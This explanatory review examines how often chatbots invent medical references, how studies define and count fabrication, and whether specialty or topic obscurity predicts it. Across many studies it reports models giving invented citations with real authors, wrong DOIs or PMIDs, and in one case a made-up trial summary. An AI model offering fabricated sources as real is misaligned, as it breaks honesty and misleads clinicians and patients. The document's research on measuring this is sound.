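# How often chatbots invent medical references, and what predicts it

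## What counts as a fabricated medical reference, and how are they counted?

A fabricated medical reference is a citation to a publication that does not exist. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes produce one when a user asks for sources on a medical question. It usually looks right. The authors may be real people who work in the field, the journal is real, and the year and page numbers are plausible. Since 2023, researchers in many clinical fields have asked chatbots for references, looked up every one and published the share that turned out to be invented. That share ranges from 0% to more than 90%, partly because the studies cover different models and topics, and partly because they use quite different definitions of a fabricated reference.

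In *ChatGPT*, an editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia*, Emsley (2023) described a typical encounter. The chatbot had suggested the thalamus as a region of interest for a brain-imaging study, and when Emsley asked for literature, it supplied five references, several under the names of established researchers. One was a real paper on a different question. Emsley could not trace three of the other four by author, title or journal, and their identifying codes led to unrelated publications. Emsley preferred "fabrication" to the usual term, "hallucination", because hallucinations are false perceptions. "Fabrication" is also more practical because some studies use "hallucination" for anything from a misspelt author to a nonexistent paper. A fabricated (or invented) reference is one for which nobody can find a matching publication.

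### The parts of a reference

A reference to a journal article normally gives the authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages. The National Library of Medicine's *Samples of Formatted References for Authors of Journal Articles* illustrates the style that medical journal editors recommend. Many references also carry an identifier, a code that points to one publication. The two common identifiers are the DOI and the PMID. A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash, and the DOI Foundation's *The Identifier* gives 10.1000/182 as an example. The foundation's lookup service resolves a DOI, which means it redirects a reader who enters the DOI to the object, usually a web page. A PMID is the number of a paper's record in the PubMed database.

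Neither code describes the paper it belongs to, so a model can write one that has the right form but belongs to a different paper. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that one model gave the exact title of a published study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the PMID of an orthodontics paper.

PubMed, run by the US National Library of Medicine, is a free database of more than 37 million citations and abstracts in biomedicine and the life sciences. It holds mostly journal articles, plus some books and chapters from the library's own archive, so a real textbook chapter or professional guideline may have no PubMed record. Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, covers a wider range of work, including articles, books, conference papers, preprints, reports and datasets. It has more than 175 million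 records, according to the announcement of its *new tool to report on completeness of open research information globally*. Researchers who check references also use Google Scholar and two other broad indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

In a memory-only test, a language model has no catalogue to consult. It assembles a reference's authors, title and journal from patterns in its training text, without checking that the reference exists. It may reproduce the reference for a famous paper word for word, but for a less familiar one it may attach a real author's name to a title that nobody has published. A search-enabled chatbot can search the web or a database before or while it answers and copy the details from the record it finds, though it may still fill gaps from memory.

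A reference can be correct, inaccurate or fabricated. A correct reference matches a real publication in every detail. An inaccurate one points to a real publication but gets at least one detail wrong, such as an author, the year or the identifier. A fabricated one matches no real publication. The model can also decline, saying that it cannot give a reliable reference and supplying none. These categories don't cover whether a real paper supports the statement that cites it. The off-topic paper among Emsley's five references, for example, was real but did not support the claim about the thalamus.

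### How a check works

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the models behind ChatGPT, write 84 short papers on varied topics in April 2023. They searched for all 636 cited works on Google, Google Scholar, PubMed, Scopus, the library catalogue WorldCat, Amazon, publishers' own sites and other sources. They accepted a work as real if they found a match or near-match on both title and authors, so they counted a real article cited under the wrong journal name as an error, not a fabrication.

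If those searches found nothing, Walters and Wilder looked for the article in the journal volume and issue that the reference named, then searched the publisher's website. A title search can miss a real article if the model has changed a few words of its title, but a person reading the issue's short contents page will recognise it. For works that did exist, they also checked the reference's authors, title, date, journal, pages and publisher, ignoring formatting errors such as capitalisation.

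Larger studies automate the title search. Topaz and colleagues searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for every title their 26 models produced, and computed how similar each title was to the search results. They treated a similarity ratio of 0.90 or higher as a candidate match, then reviewed it by hand in case it was a different paper with a similar title. Searching beyond PubMed was useful because OpenAlex turned up 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature. Automated checks make mistakes. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the checking system used in an audit of such papers had a precision of 91%. If precision has its usual meaning, about one in eleven of the system's flags was a false alarm.

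A careful study also uses a second rater. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026), two specialists in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injury and stroke, scored 300 references without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on 286. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when raters always agree, was 0.91. Agreement was lower in *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026), a study of chatbot answers about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. The raters initially agreed on 80.9% of citations, with a kappa of 0.70. One likely reason is that many of the citations mentioned a guideline without enough bibliographic detail to look it up, so raters had to decide how to classify them.

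### Rival scoring rules

Two teams can run the same searches, get the same results and still report different fabrication rates, because they define "fabricated" differently.

Topaz and colleagues call a reference fabricated only if its title matches no paper in any of their four indexes. If the title is real but no identifier leads to the paper, they record a partial match. When they accepted PMIDs but ignored DOIs, the share of responses counted as verifiable fell from 30.9% to 18.0%. The fabrication rate did not change, because it depends only on titles.

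Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, counted a reference as hallucinated if any two of the title, first author and year were wrong. Under this rule, a real paper cited with its exact title counts as hallucinated if the first author and year are wrong. The rule is also unclear when an invented title is attributed to a real researcher, because there is no true author or year to compare with. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?*, adopted the rule and resolved this second problem by adding that a reference that does not exist always counts.

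A rule that requires PubMed indexing can also reject real sources. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, Kutluay and Kondil (2026) gave zero points to any source they could not verify as a PubMed-indexed article, including books and guidelines. They had asked the chatbot for PubMed-indexed references, so a real textbook failed the request without being fabricated. Counting every zero score as a fabrication would therefore overestimate the fabrication rate.

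The broadest rule counts a reference as hallucinated if it contains any error at all. Seifi and Seyfi used this as their main outcome.

A hypothetical list of ten references shows how much the counting rules differ. Five correctly cite journal articles. One cites a real article correctly except for its DOI. One has the right title but the wrong first author and year. One correctly cites a book chapter that is not in PubMed. The last two have invented titles, authors and years.

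| References in the list | Title in no index | Two of title, first author and year wrong | Absent from PubMed | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct articles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One article, wrong DOI only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One article, right title, wrong first author and year | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One correct book chapter outside PubMed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two references with non-existent titles | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
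| Reported rate | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The two rates of 30% agree only by coincidence. Both rules count the two invented references, but Chelli's rule also counts the article with the wrong author and year, while the PubMed rule also counts the book chapter, which has no errors.

The gap can be much wider in real answers, because identifiers are often wrong. Chelli and colleagues tested GPT-4, answering from memory only, in July 2023, and their rule gave a fabrication rate of 28.6% (34 of 119 references). The other 85 references were to real papers, but only 17 of them had a correct DOI. If the researchers had counted every reference with an error as fabricated, the rate would have been at least 85%.

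A severity scale grades errors instead of drawing a single line between real and fabricated references. Seifi and Seyfi scored each reference from 0 to 3: 0 for fully accurate, 1 for a minor slip such as a typo in an author's name or a page number, 2 for a wrong title, author, journal or year, and 3 for complete fabrication. They collected 300 references from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 in March 2026, all with search switched off. The same references can fairly be described as 55.0% with some error, 40% with a major error or worse, or 28.3% fabricated.

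Other scales add up faults instead of ranking them. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2024) proposed a scoring tool after consulting two senior librarians and 23 physicians about which details to check. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* (2026) simplified it to one penalty point each for a wrong title, wrong authors, wrong journal, wrong year and wrong DOI. This version is easy to calculate, but it penalizes a mistyped DOI as much as a title that can't be found, and an average score doesn't show how many references were invented.

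### Where to set the threshold

An automated check needs a cut-off for how closely a reference must match a real record, and the cut-off can matter as much as the scoring rule. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references that ten models produced from memory alone, across four academic fields including biomedicine. Software compared each reference with records in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored the match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The software based the title score on the number of words the two titles shared, divided by the number of distinct words across both.

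If a model replaces three words in a real ten-word title, the two versions share seven of their thirteen distinct words. The title then earns about 32 points, and the right authors and year bring the total to about 72. A reference with a perfect title but entirely wrong authors and the wrong year scores at most 60.

Naser classed references scoring 80 or more as confirmed, those scoring 65 to 79 as probable, and those scoring lower as hallucinated. In the main results, he counted only confirmed matches as real, so the reference that scored 72 counts as hallucinated. Counting probable matches as real too lowers the combined hallucination rate for all ten models from 41.7% to 17.4%, and the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, from 56.8% to 22.8%.

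The order of the models changes too. Haiku 4.5 is the worst of the ten at the strict cut-off and second worst at the looser one. With the looser cut-off, Kimi K2.5 drops from sixth to last, GPT-5-nano drops from second to fifth, and Llama 4 Scout rises from ninth to sixth.

Naser's validation sample suggests that the looser figure is nearer the truth than 56.8%. GPT-4.1-mini, a different model with web search, looked for 75 references from each band. It found all 75 confirmed references, 71 of the probable ones, and 8 of those that had fallen below the looser cut-off and been classed as hallucinated. If those proportions held for Haiku 4.5, its true rate would be about 22%, very close to the looser figure, because the few invented references among the probable matches would nearly offset the real ones among the rejected. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and mixes all ten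 models, and the validator was itself a language model. Naser's headline rates are best read as upper bounds, which is how Naser describes them in the discussion of limitations.

### The denominator

A fabrication rate also depends on whether the denominator includes responses in which the model declined to give a reference. This hardly mattered in most early studies, because models nearly always supplied something, but some newer models often decline. In April and July 2026, Topaz and colleagues asked each model for one missing reference at a time, without search. Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses. It fabricated a reference in 10.2% of all responses, the lowest rate among the 26 models, but in 21.3% of the responses where it gave one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined less than 3% of the time and fabricated a reference in 13.0% of all responses, a rate that barely changes when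 the responses where it declined are excluded. Opus 4.8 therefore has a lower rate than Sonnet 4.5 when all responses are counted, but a higher one when only responses with a reference are.

Both calculations are legitimate. Someone choosing a chatbot may care how often a request produces an invented reference, which is measured by invented references as a share of all responses. A clinician who already has a reference on the screen needs invented references as a share of the references given.

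Comparisons between models are also distorted when a chatbot gives no references for some questions. Uçar and colleagues ran the scabies study in December 2025 through the chatbots' public websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no references for 10 of the 20 questions, and DeepSeek gave none for three. All three chatbots gave references for only nine questions, and the statistical test used only those nine. They may well be the questions for which references were easiest to supply.

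Vague citations raise a similar difficulty. In the hypospadias study, unspecific mentions of guidelines were a separate category. Of ChatGPT-4o's 33 citations, 21 were vague in this way and 5 were fabricated. The fabrication rate is therefore 15% of all citations, but 42% of the 12 that were specific enough to look up.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) requested 9,120 references, ten from each of 38 models on each of 24 topics. The models produced 8,913, and merging 84 titles repeated within a single answer left 8,829 for analysis. The paper reports all three totals, so readers can recalculate the result using any of them.

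### References from one answer are not independent

Most studies ask for several references at once, often ten, and count each as a separate observation. But references in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. In Seifi and Seyfi's data, all ten references that Grok-4 gave on raised pressure inside the skull were accurate, and all ten that it gave on brain monitoring contained an error. A hundred references from ten such answers therefore provide less evidence about the model than a hundred references requested separately.

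If each answer contains *m* references and the correlation between outcomes within an answer is *ρ*, the variance of the estimated rate is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if the references were independent. With ten references per answer and a correlation of 0.25, the factor is 3.25, so a hundred references carry about as much information as 31 independent ones.

Seifi and Seyfi accounted for the possibility that references in the same answer are not independent, and this changed a conclusion. Grok-4 fabricated 50% of its references and GPT-5.3 fabricated 27%, a ratio of 1.85. If the 200 references had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 1.3 to 2.7, which would suggest a real difference. With the references grouped by answer, the interval runs from 0.95 to 3.59, which includes 1, meaning no difference. Topaz and colleagues handled the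 same problem by resampling their 69 test passages 10,000 times, keeping all the responses to a passage together, and taking their intervals from the spread of the results. Many smaller studies make no such adjustment, so their stated margins of error are too narrow.

Repeated references can substantially change the measured accuracy rate. Kutluay and Kondil collected 45 references from ChatGPT-5.3 in one session in March 2026, with search on, but these came from only 36 different sources. One review article appeared eight times, and those were eight of the 11 fully accurate references. The share that was fully accurate was 24.4% when every reference was counted, but 11% (4 of 36) when each source was counted once.

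## How often are references invented, and does the specialty matter?

The first systematic counts appeared in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and in most of them around half or more of the medical references were invented. Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu (2023), in *Learning to fake it*, checked 59 references that GPT-3.5 had given in answer to medical questions and found that 41 (69%) did not exist. Most of the invented references named researchers who had published on the subject and had relevant-sounding titles. In radiology, Wagner and Ertl-Wagner asked an early version of ChatGPT 88 questions from everyday practice, and it supplied 343 references. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an article on patient education in heart imaging, 64% of them appeared to be invented. Of the references that could be found online, only 38% contained enough information to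 answer the question.

In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) deliberately varied the specialty. On 12 April 2023 they had GPT-3.5 write 30 short papers for a general audience, one on each of three themes (prevention, recent advances and healthcare disparities) in each of ten specialties. The prompt asked for at least three references to papers in Medline, the largest part of PubMed, with their PubMed ID numbers (PMIDs). Two researchers looked up all 115 references and found that 54 (47%) did not exist, 53 were real but inaccurate, and 8 were correct.

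Two days later, Moskatel and Zhang (2023), in *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, began asking the same model whether each of 47 drugs prevents migraine, and requested three citations "if they exist". After removing duplicates, they also had 115 references, by coincidence. Of these, 76 (66%) did not exist, and another 6 combined the title of a real paper with invented details. As a control, the list included five drugs with no role in migraine. GPT-3.5 gave no references for one of these, the diabetes drug acarbose, and 12 for the other four, all of them invented. One described a trial of the heartburn drug famotidine combined with a painkiller, and came with a summary reporting that the combination significantly reduced migraines.

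Some early studies found much lower rates. *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* (2023) reports that 31% of the 610 references ChatGPT gave kidney specialists were invented. Walters and Wilder list a study by Athaluri and colleagues in which an early ChatGPT invented 17% of 178 medical references. Across the six early studies in their list, one of them in geography, 51% of 732 references were invented, but the radiology study supplied nearly half of those 732 references. All these figures describe models that OpenAI replaced long ago.

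### What studies have found since 2025

Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. In the neurocritical care study of March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked for ten peer-reviewed references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics, and told the models not to fabricate anything. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 invented 27%, and Grok-4 invented 50%. The combined rate of 28.3% depends heavily on which models the researchers chose, and would have been 17.5% without Grok-4.

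A missing DOI or PMID was a weak sign that a reference was invented. About 54% of the invented references had neither, compared with 26% of the real ones, but DeepSeek-V3 included an identifier with every reference it invented.

The largest recent count in a single specialty comes from orthopaedics. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned 70 recommendations from four American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons guidelines into questions. The guidelines covered hip fractures in older adults, rotator cuff injuries, hip dysplasia in infants, and cancer that has spread to the thigh bone. In February and March 2026, five medical students each asked the paid version of ChatGPT-5 all 70 questions and requested supporting references. The 350 answers contained 2,736 references, of which 195 (7.13%) counted as fabricated and 1,350 (49.34%) were correct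 in every detail.

At least half of the answers contained no fabricated references, while the worst contained seven. Only 28 answers (8%) had an error-free reference list. ChatGPT could search the web throughout without being told to, but nobody recorded when it did, so the result describes the product as people use it and cannot show how much search helped. The 7.13% figure may somewhat overestimate the share of references to papers that don't exist, because the definition included real studies that PubMed does not index. Only one student checked each answer, so some checking mistakes in either direction probably went unnoticed.

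Chatbots differed as widely in general surgery as in neurocritical care. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) put six typical patient questions, on topics such as the symptoms of appendicitis and the risks of gallbladder removal, to nine chatbots. On 20 August 2025 they asked each question twice, once as written and once with "Please provide references" added, and collected 1,249 references. Five chatbots invented none: ChatGPT-5 Think, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and two versions of Perplexity, a search service built on language models. Among the other four, the average share of invented references per answer was 1.9% for ChatGPT-5, 10% for DeepSeek R1, 25% for DeepSeek's DeepThink mode and 34% for Grok 3.

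Those last four were also the only chatbots that never gave references unless asked. A likely reason is that the other five were searching the web as they answered, although the test did not compare search settings. The highest rates are imprecise because Grok 3 and DeepThink each gave references in only six answers, about five per answer. Sidhu and colleagues also scored irrelevant references as hallucinated, so some of the references counted as invented may have been real.

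Two dermatology studies from December 2025 gave very different results. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2* (Uçar, Bostan and colleagues, 2026) tested the three chatbots on 20 questions about rosacea, a chronic inflammation of the facial skin, taken from the question-and-answer site Quora. The researchers asked each question with search off and did not mention references until a follow-up message, which requested full citations for the sources used. The chatbots had not consulted any sources, so they could only propose some afterwards.

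In the rosacea study, ChatGPT-5.2 gave 152 references. In the answers that contained invented references, these made up 18.2% to 50.0% of the list. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 103 references, and its range was 10.0% to 58.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no references for 14 of the 20 questions and 43 for the other six, and only one of those six answers contained any invented references. These ranges describe single answers, so they can't be compared directly with rates such as the 7.13% in orthopaedics.

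Uçar and colleagues, largely the same team, ran the scabies study in the same week with the same follow-up message. They found no invented references in any of ChatGPT-5.2's 20 answers. Two of DeepSeek's answers contained invented references, which made up 16.7% and 20.0% of the references listed. In Claude's worst answer, 25% were invented. According to the abstract, DeepSeek had the higher hallucination rates, but Claude ranked worst in the statistical test, well behind DeepSeek, so it is unclear which of the two performed worse.

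A chatbot can invent few references and still give an unhelpful list. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, published in July 2026, found that Gemini-2.5-Pro invented none of its 40 citations, but 34 of them were mentions of guidelines too vague to look up. DeepSeek invented 13 of 39 (33%), and the Chinese chatbot Zhipu Qingyan invented 4 of 17 (24%). The reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians that draws on medical literature.

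A few studies have found no invented references in general chatbots. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and the medical chatbot Docus. Their links led to real organisations such as the World Health Organization, and every linked study came from a peer-reviewed journal, though some links to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later stopped working. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, which covered common cancer operations, found that all of Gemini's references were legitimate. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok gave no references, so the study could not measure how often they invent them. Results differ when the task is to find journal articles. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (October 2026),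 every AI tool except OpenEvidence returned some invented citations.

A *BMJ Open* audit widely covered in the press in spring 2026 did not produce a comparable fabrication rate. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation (BMJ, *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete*, 2026). The median completeness score for references was 40% (CIDRAP, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*), and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

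A reference to a real paper can be incomplete, so a completeness score of 40% does not mean that 60% of the references were invented. The models were also old by the time the results came out. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test* lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from November 2022. The audit scored answers highest on vaccines and cancer and lowest on nutrition, but those scores did not measure the quality of the references.

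The table brings together the studies that report a fabrication rate, or at least a range for single answers.

| Study and subject | Models and test date | Search | References | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel and colleagues, medical questions | GPT-3.5, early 2023 | None | 59 | 69% |
| Wagner and Ertl-Wagner, radiology | Early ChatGPT, published 2023 | None | 343 | 64% |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, ten specialties | GPT-3.5, April 2023 | None | 115 | 47% |
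| Moskatel and Zhang, migraine | GPT-3.5, April 2023 | None | 115 | 66% |
| Sidhu and colleagues, general surgery | Nine chatbots, August 2025 | Not compared | 1,249 | 0% for five chatbots; ChatGPT-5 1.9%; DeepSeek R1 10%; DeepThink 25%; Grok 3 34% |
| Uçar and colleagues, rosacea | Three chatbots, December 2025 | Off | 298 | Worst single answer: Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5%; ChatGPT-5.2 50%; DeepSeek-V3.2 58.3% |
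| Uçar and colleagues, scabies | Three chatbots, December 2025 | Default settings | Total not given | ChatGPT-5.2 0%; worst single answer: DeepSeek 20%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 25% |
| Seifi and Seyfi, neurocritical care | Three models, March 2026 | Off | 300 | DeepSeek-V3 8%; GPT-5.3 27%; Grok-4 50% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, orthopaedics | ChatGPT-5, February–March 2026 | Available, use not recorded | 2,736 | 7.13% |

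### Does the specialty itself predict the rate?

In the table, chatbots invented references less often in orthopaedics than in neurocritical care, but any of several differences between the studies could account for the gap. ChatGPT-5 could search the web in the orthopaedic study, while the neurocritical models worked from memory. The two teams also used different prompts and definitions.

Studies within one specialty disagree just as much. In dermatology, ChatGPT-5.2 invented no references on scabies, but in some answers on rosacea it invented as many as half of the list. The scoring rules can't explain this, because the scabies study used the broader rule, which also counts some real papers as invented. The same nursing specialist checked the references in both studies. The remaining possible explanations are the topic, chance (each chatbot got each question only once) or search, which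 the rosacea team kept off and the scabies team left at the default setting.

Two teams that tested GPT-3.5 on neurology within the same week in April 2023 also found different rates. It invented 4 of the 13 references (31%) in the neurology papers that Bhattacharyya and colleagues requested, but 66% of the references in the other team's study, which covered migraine drugs. The rate in the migraine study also varied widely by drug. Fourteen of the drugs had official US approval for preventing migraine or good evidence in the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines. Counting duplicates, GPT-3.5 invented 16 of the 42 references for these drugs (38%), compared with 63 of 81 (78%) for the others.

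The fairest evidence comes from studies that give the same model the same kind of request in several specialties. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the share of invented references ranged from 10% in immunology to 75% in pulmonology, with dermatology at 64%, orthopaedics at 50%, and cardiology and neurology both at 31%. The difference across all ten specialties was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but each specialty contributed only three papers and between 9 and 14 references. Even if the references were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 47% to 91% for pulmonology (9 of 12) and 13% to 58% for cardiology (4 of 13), which overlap. The real uncertainty is larger because the references came in groups of about four per paper.

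A paper's theme made a clearer difference than its specialty. GPT-3.5 invented 66% of the references in papers on healthcare disparities, 36% in those on prevention and 34% in those on recent advances (p = 0.007). Every specialty had one paper on each theme, so the mix of specialties cannot explain the gap. Within cardiology, for example, questions about unequal access to heart care and about preventing heart disease draw on different literatures.

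Seifi and Seyfi compared ten topics within one subspecialty. Across the three models combined, the share of invented references was highest for monitoring the injured brain with several instruments at once (50%). The next highest shares were for delayed loss of blood supply after a burst aneurysm (46.7%) and super-refractory status epilepticus, a seizure that persists or returns after a day or more of anaesthesia (43.3%). The share was lowest for controlling blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage (6.7%).

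Ranked by how often each model invented references, the topics fall in a broadly similar order for GPT-5.3 and Grok-4. Both invented references much more often on monitoring and seizures than on blood pressure. The exception was raised pressure inside the skull, where GPT-5.3 invented 7 of its 10 references and Grok-4 invented none. DeepSeek-V3 invented only eight references in total, too few to rank its topics. The similarity between GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 is some evidence that the topic matters, even if the exact percentages are unreliable.

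The differences between topics are unreliable. Each topic's rate rests on three answers of ten references, one from each model. The paper reports that invented references were 7.5 times as common for brain monitoring as for blood pressure, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.87 to 30. That interval is very wide, and it is only as wide as it would be if the 30 references per topic were fully independent. The comparison also uses the topic with the lowest rate as its baseline, which tends to exaggerate the differences from the others. Seifi and Seyfi estimate that the topic comparisons had only a 30% to 80% chance of detecting small to moderate differences, and they describe the results as exploratory. They suggest that the models invented fewer references on topics with large clinical trials, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

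The orthopaedic study is much larger, but it is less informative about subspecialties than its size suggests. Bernstein and colleagues report that the frequency of errors varied between the four guidelines, but they did not test the differences statistically. The contrast was clearest for infant hip dysplasia, where none of the 45 answers had a completely correct reference list. At the overall rate of 8%, three or four would have had one. However, the 45 answers came from only nine questions, each asked five times, so a few difficult questions could produce the same result. The contrast also concerns errors of any kind, so it does not show that ChatGPT-5 invented more references on this topic.

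The nephrology study gives percentages for fabricated references by area of kidney medicine, from 1% for acute kidney injury to 18% for electrolyte disorders. These are probably each area's share of all the invented references, which depends partly on how many references the area had. They can't be fabrication rates, because the overall rate was 31%, higher than the figure for any area.

Naser provides the largest comparison, though it compares academic fields, not medical specialties. The prompts differed only in their subject and the period of literature they asked for. At the strict cut-off, the hallucination rate was 26.6% in artificial intelligence and language processing, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering.

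Field mattered somewhat less than the choice of model. Naser measured both with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one completely determines the other. It was 0.193 for field and 0.236 for model. The range was 23.5 percentage points across fields and 45.4 across models.

The strict cut-off inflates all four field rates, because 58.3% of the references classed as hallucinated were probable matches to real papers. If that share were the same in every field, the rates at the looser cut-off would be about 11% for artificial intelligence, 16% for biomedicine, 17% for climate science and 21% for structural engineering. But the share may well differ between fields. Semantic Scholar, one of the three databases, is particularly useful for computer science and biomedicine, so the software may have missed more real papers in engineering than in those fields. The order of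 the fields is plausible, but the size of the gaps between them is uncertain.

Specialties also differ in the kinds of sources their questions call for, which can greatly affect how often references are invented. When Walters and Wilder tested GPT-4 in April 2023, it invented 8% of the books it cited, 18% of the journal articles and 70% of the book chapters. GPT-4 cited only 23 chapters, but GPT-3.5 also invented 70% of the chapters it cited. In the surgical study, the mix of sources changed significantly with the question. The two questions about cancer drew more journal articles and more material from charities and professional societies, while the one about weight-loss surgery drew more commercial health websites.

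This may help explain the low rates in the studies of vaccines and surgery. A chatbot can often answer patients' questions about common conditions by citing a page from a public health agency or a large hospital, which involves fewer details to get wrong than a journal article's authors, title, volume and pages. A low rate for patient questions in a specialty is therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot will invent references when a doctor in the same specialty asks for recent trials.

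On present evidence, specialty poorly predicts how many references a chatbot will invent. Rates vary at least as much between topics within a specialty as between specialties, and the choice of model often matters more than either. No study has yet given current models the same prompts across many specialties and collected enough separate answers in each to rank the specialties.

### How do human authors compare?

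Reference lists written by people contain errors too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite four studies, published between 1985 and 2005, that found inaccuracies in 4% to 48% of citations in medical and biomedical journals. These studies are an imperfect comparison for chatbots because the two oldest appeared before PMIDs and DOIs existed, so the people whose references they checked had fewer details to get wrong.

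For references to real papers alone, some chatbots' error rates fall within that range. Walters and Wilder found a substantive error in 43% of the real works cited by GPT-3.5 and 24% of those cited by GPT-4. In the orthopaedic study, about 47% of the references that did not count as fabricated had at least one error under a strict rule covering seven details, including the PMID. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' early results were much worse, with 53 of the 61 real references (87%) inaccurate.

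The larger difference is that a language model's errors can affect the details a reader would search for. Someone who copies a reference from a paper may mistype a page number or misspell a name, but the other details usually still lead to the paper. Bernstein and colleagues found wrong titles in 30.7% of chatbot references, and many of the titles were cut short or blended from those of two similar studies. Some author lists included researchers who had worked on related studies, or people who did not exist. When the journal was wrong, the volume and pages often were too.

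Wrong titles were less common in Walters and Wilder's study. Only 3% of the real works that GPT-4 cited had a wrong title, while 16% had the wrong date. Part of the difference comes from their matching rule, under which a reference with a badly garbled title would have counted as fabricated.

Of the rejected references, 58.3% were probably real papers, and Naser classed another 31% as corrupted versions of real titles. A further 4.7% resembled real work only loosely, and 6.0% resembled nothing in the databases. Many of the references counted as invented under a strict standard are therefore based on real papers that the model reproduced imperfectly.

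Readers may still be unable to trace a reference of this kind. In the migraine study, GPT-3.5 cited a paper on patient-reported outcomes from a trial of the drug erenumab. Moskatel and Zhang thought the title might be a variant of a real one, but no paper with that exact title existed. The DOI led to an unrelated article in *Neurology*, and the PMID belonged to a paper about COVID-19 and children with diabetes.

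## Are references on little-known topics invented more often, and why?

The large differences between topics within one specialty may arise because a language model can reliably reproduce a reference only if it appeared often enough in the training text, and the literature on some topics is much less prominent than on others. Most studies that have tested this explanation support it, but the evidence that models get the details of obscure papers wrong is stronger than the evidence that they invent whole papers on obscure topics.

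### How a model produces a false reference

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks one of the likelier ones. If a reference appeared hundreds of times in the training text, one token is far more probable than the others at nearly every step, and the model reproduces the reference exactly. If the reference appeared once or twice, many tokens are about equally probable. The model still picks one, and the finished reference looks as convincing as an accurate one.

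Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot, with search off, for a trial of breathing exercises for chronic hiccups. Suppose also that one such trial exists and 12 later papers cite it. The title is the easiest part to get nearly right, because the question supplies most of the words and trial titles often end with "a randomized controlled trial". The most probable name for the first author is one that often appears near "hiccups" in the training text, which might be the trial's real author or someone who wrote a better-known review.

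If the model has written the reviewer's name as first author, the names of that person's usual colleagues become more probable as coauthors, and the list grows to a normal length for a medical trial. Only a few journals publish such trials, so a guess at the journal has a fair chance of being right. The year is a guess within a range of about a decade, and because many journals number their volumes by year, a wrong year often means a wrong volume. The DOI is usually the hardest part to get right. Its prefix often follows from the publisher, but the suffix may contain digits that can't be predicted from the rest of the reference, and one wrong digit can lead to another paper or to nothing.

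If a model got each of six fields in a reference right 80% of the time, and errors in different fields were independent, only 26% of its references would be fully correct.

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, examines a reference that GPT-4.1 invented when asked for papers on a method of ranking customers. The model combined pieces of several publications into a nonexistent 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Two of the four surnames it listed belong to coauthors of a real paper on product design, the first words of the title match those of a real 2005 paper, and the journal is real.

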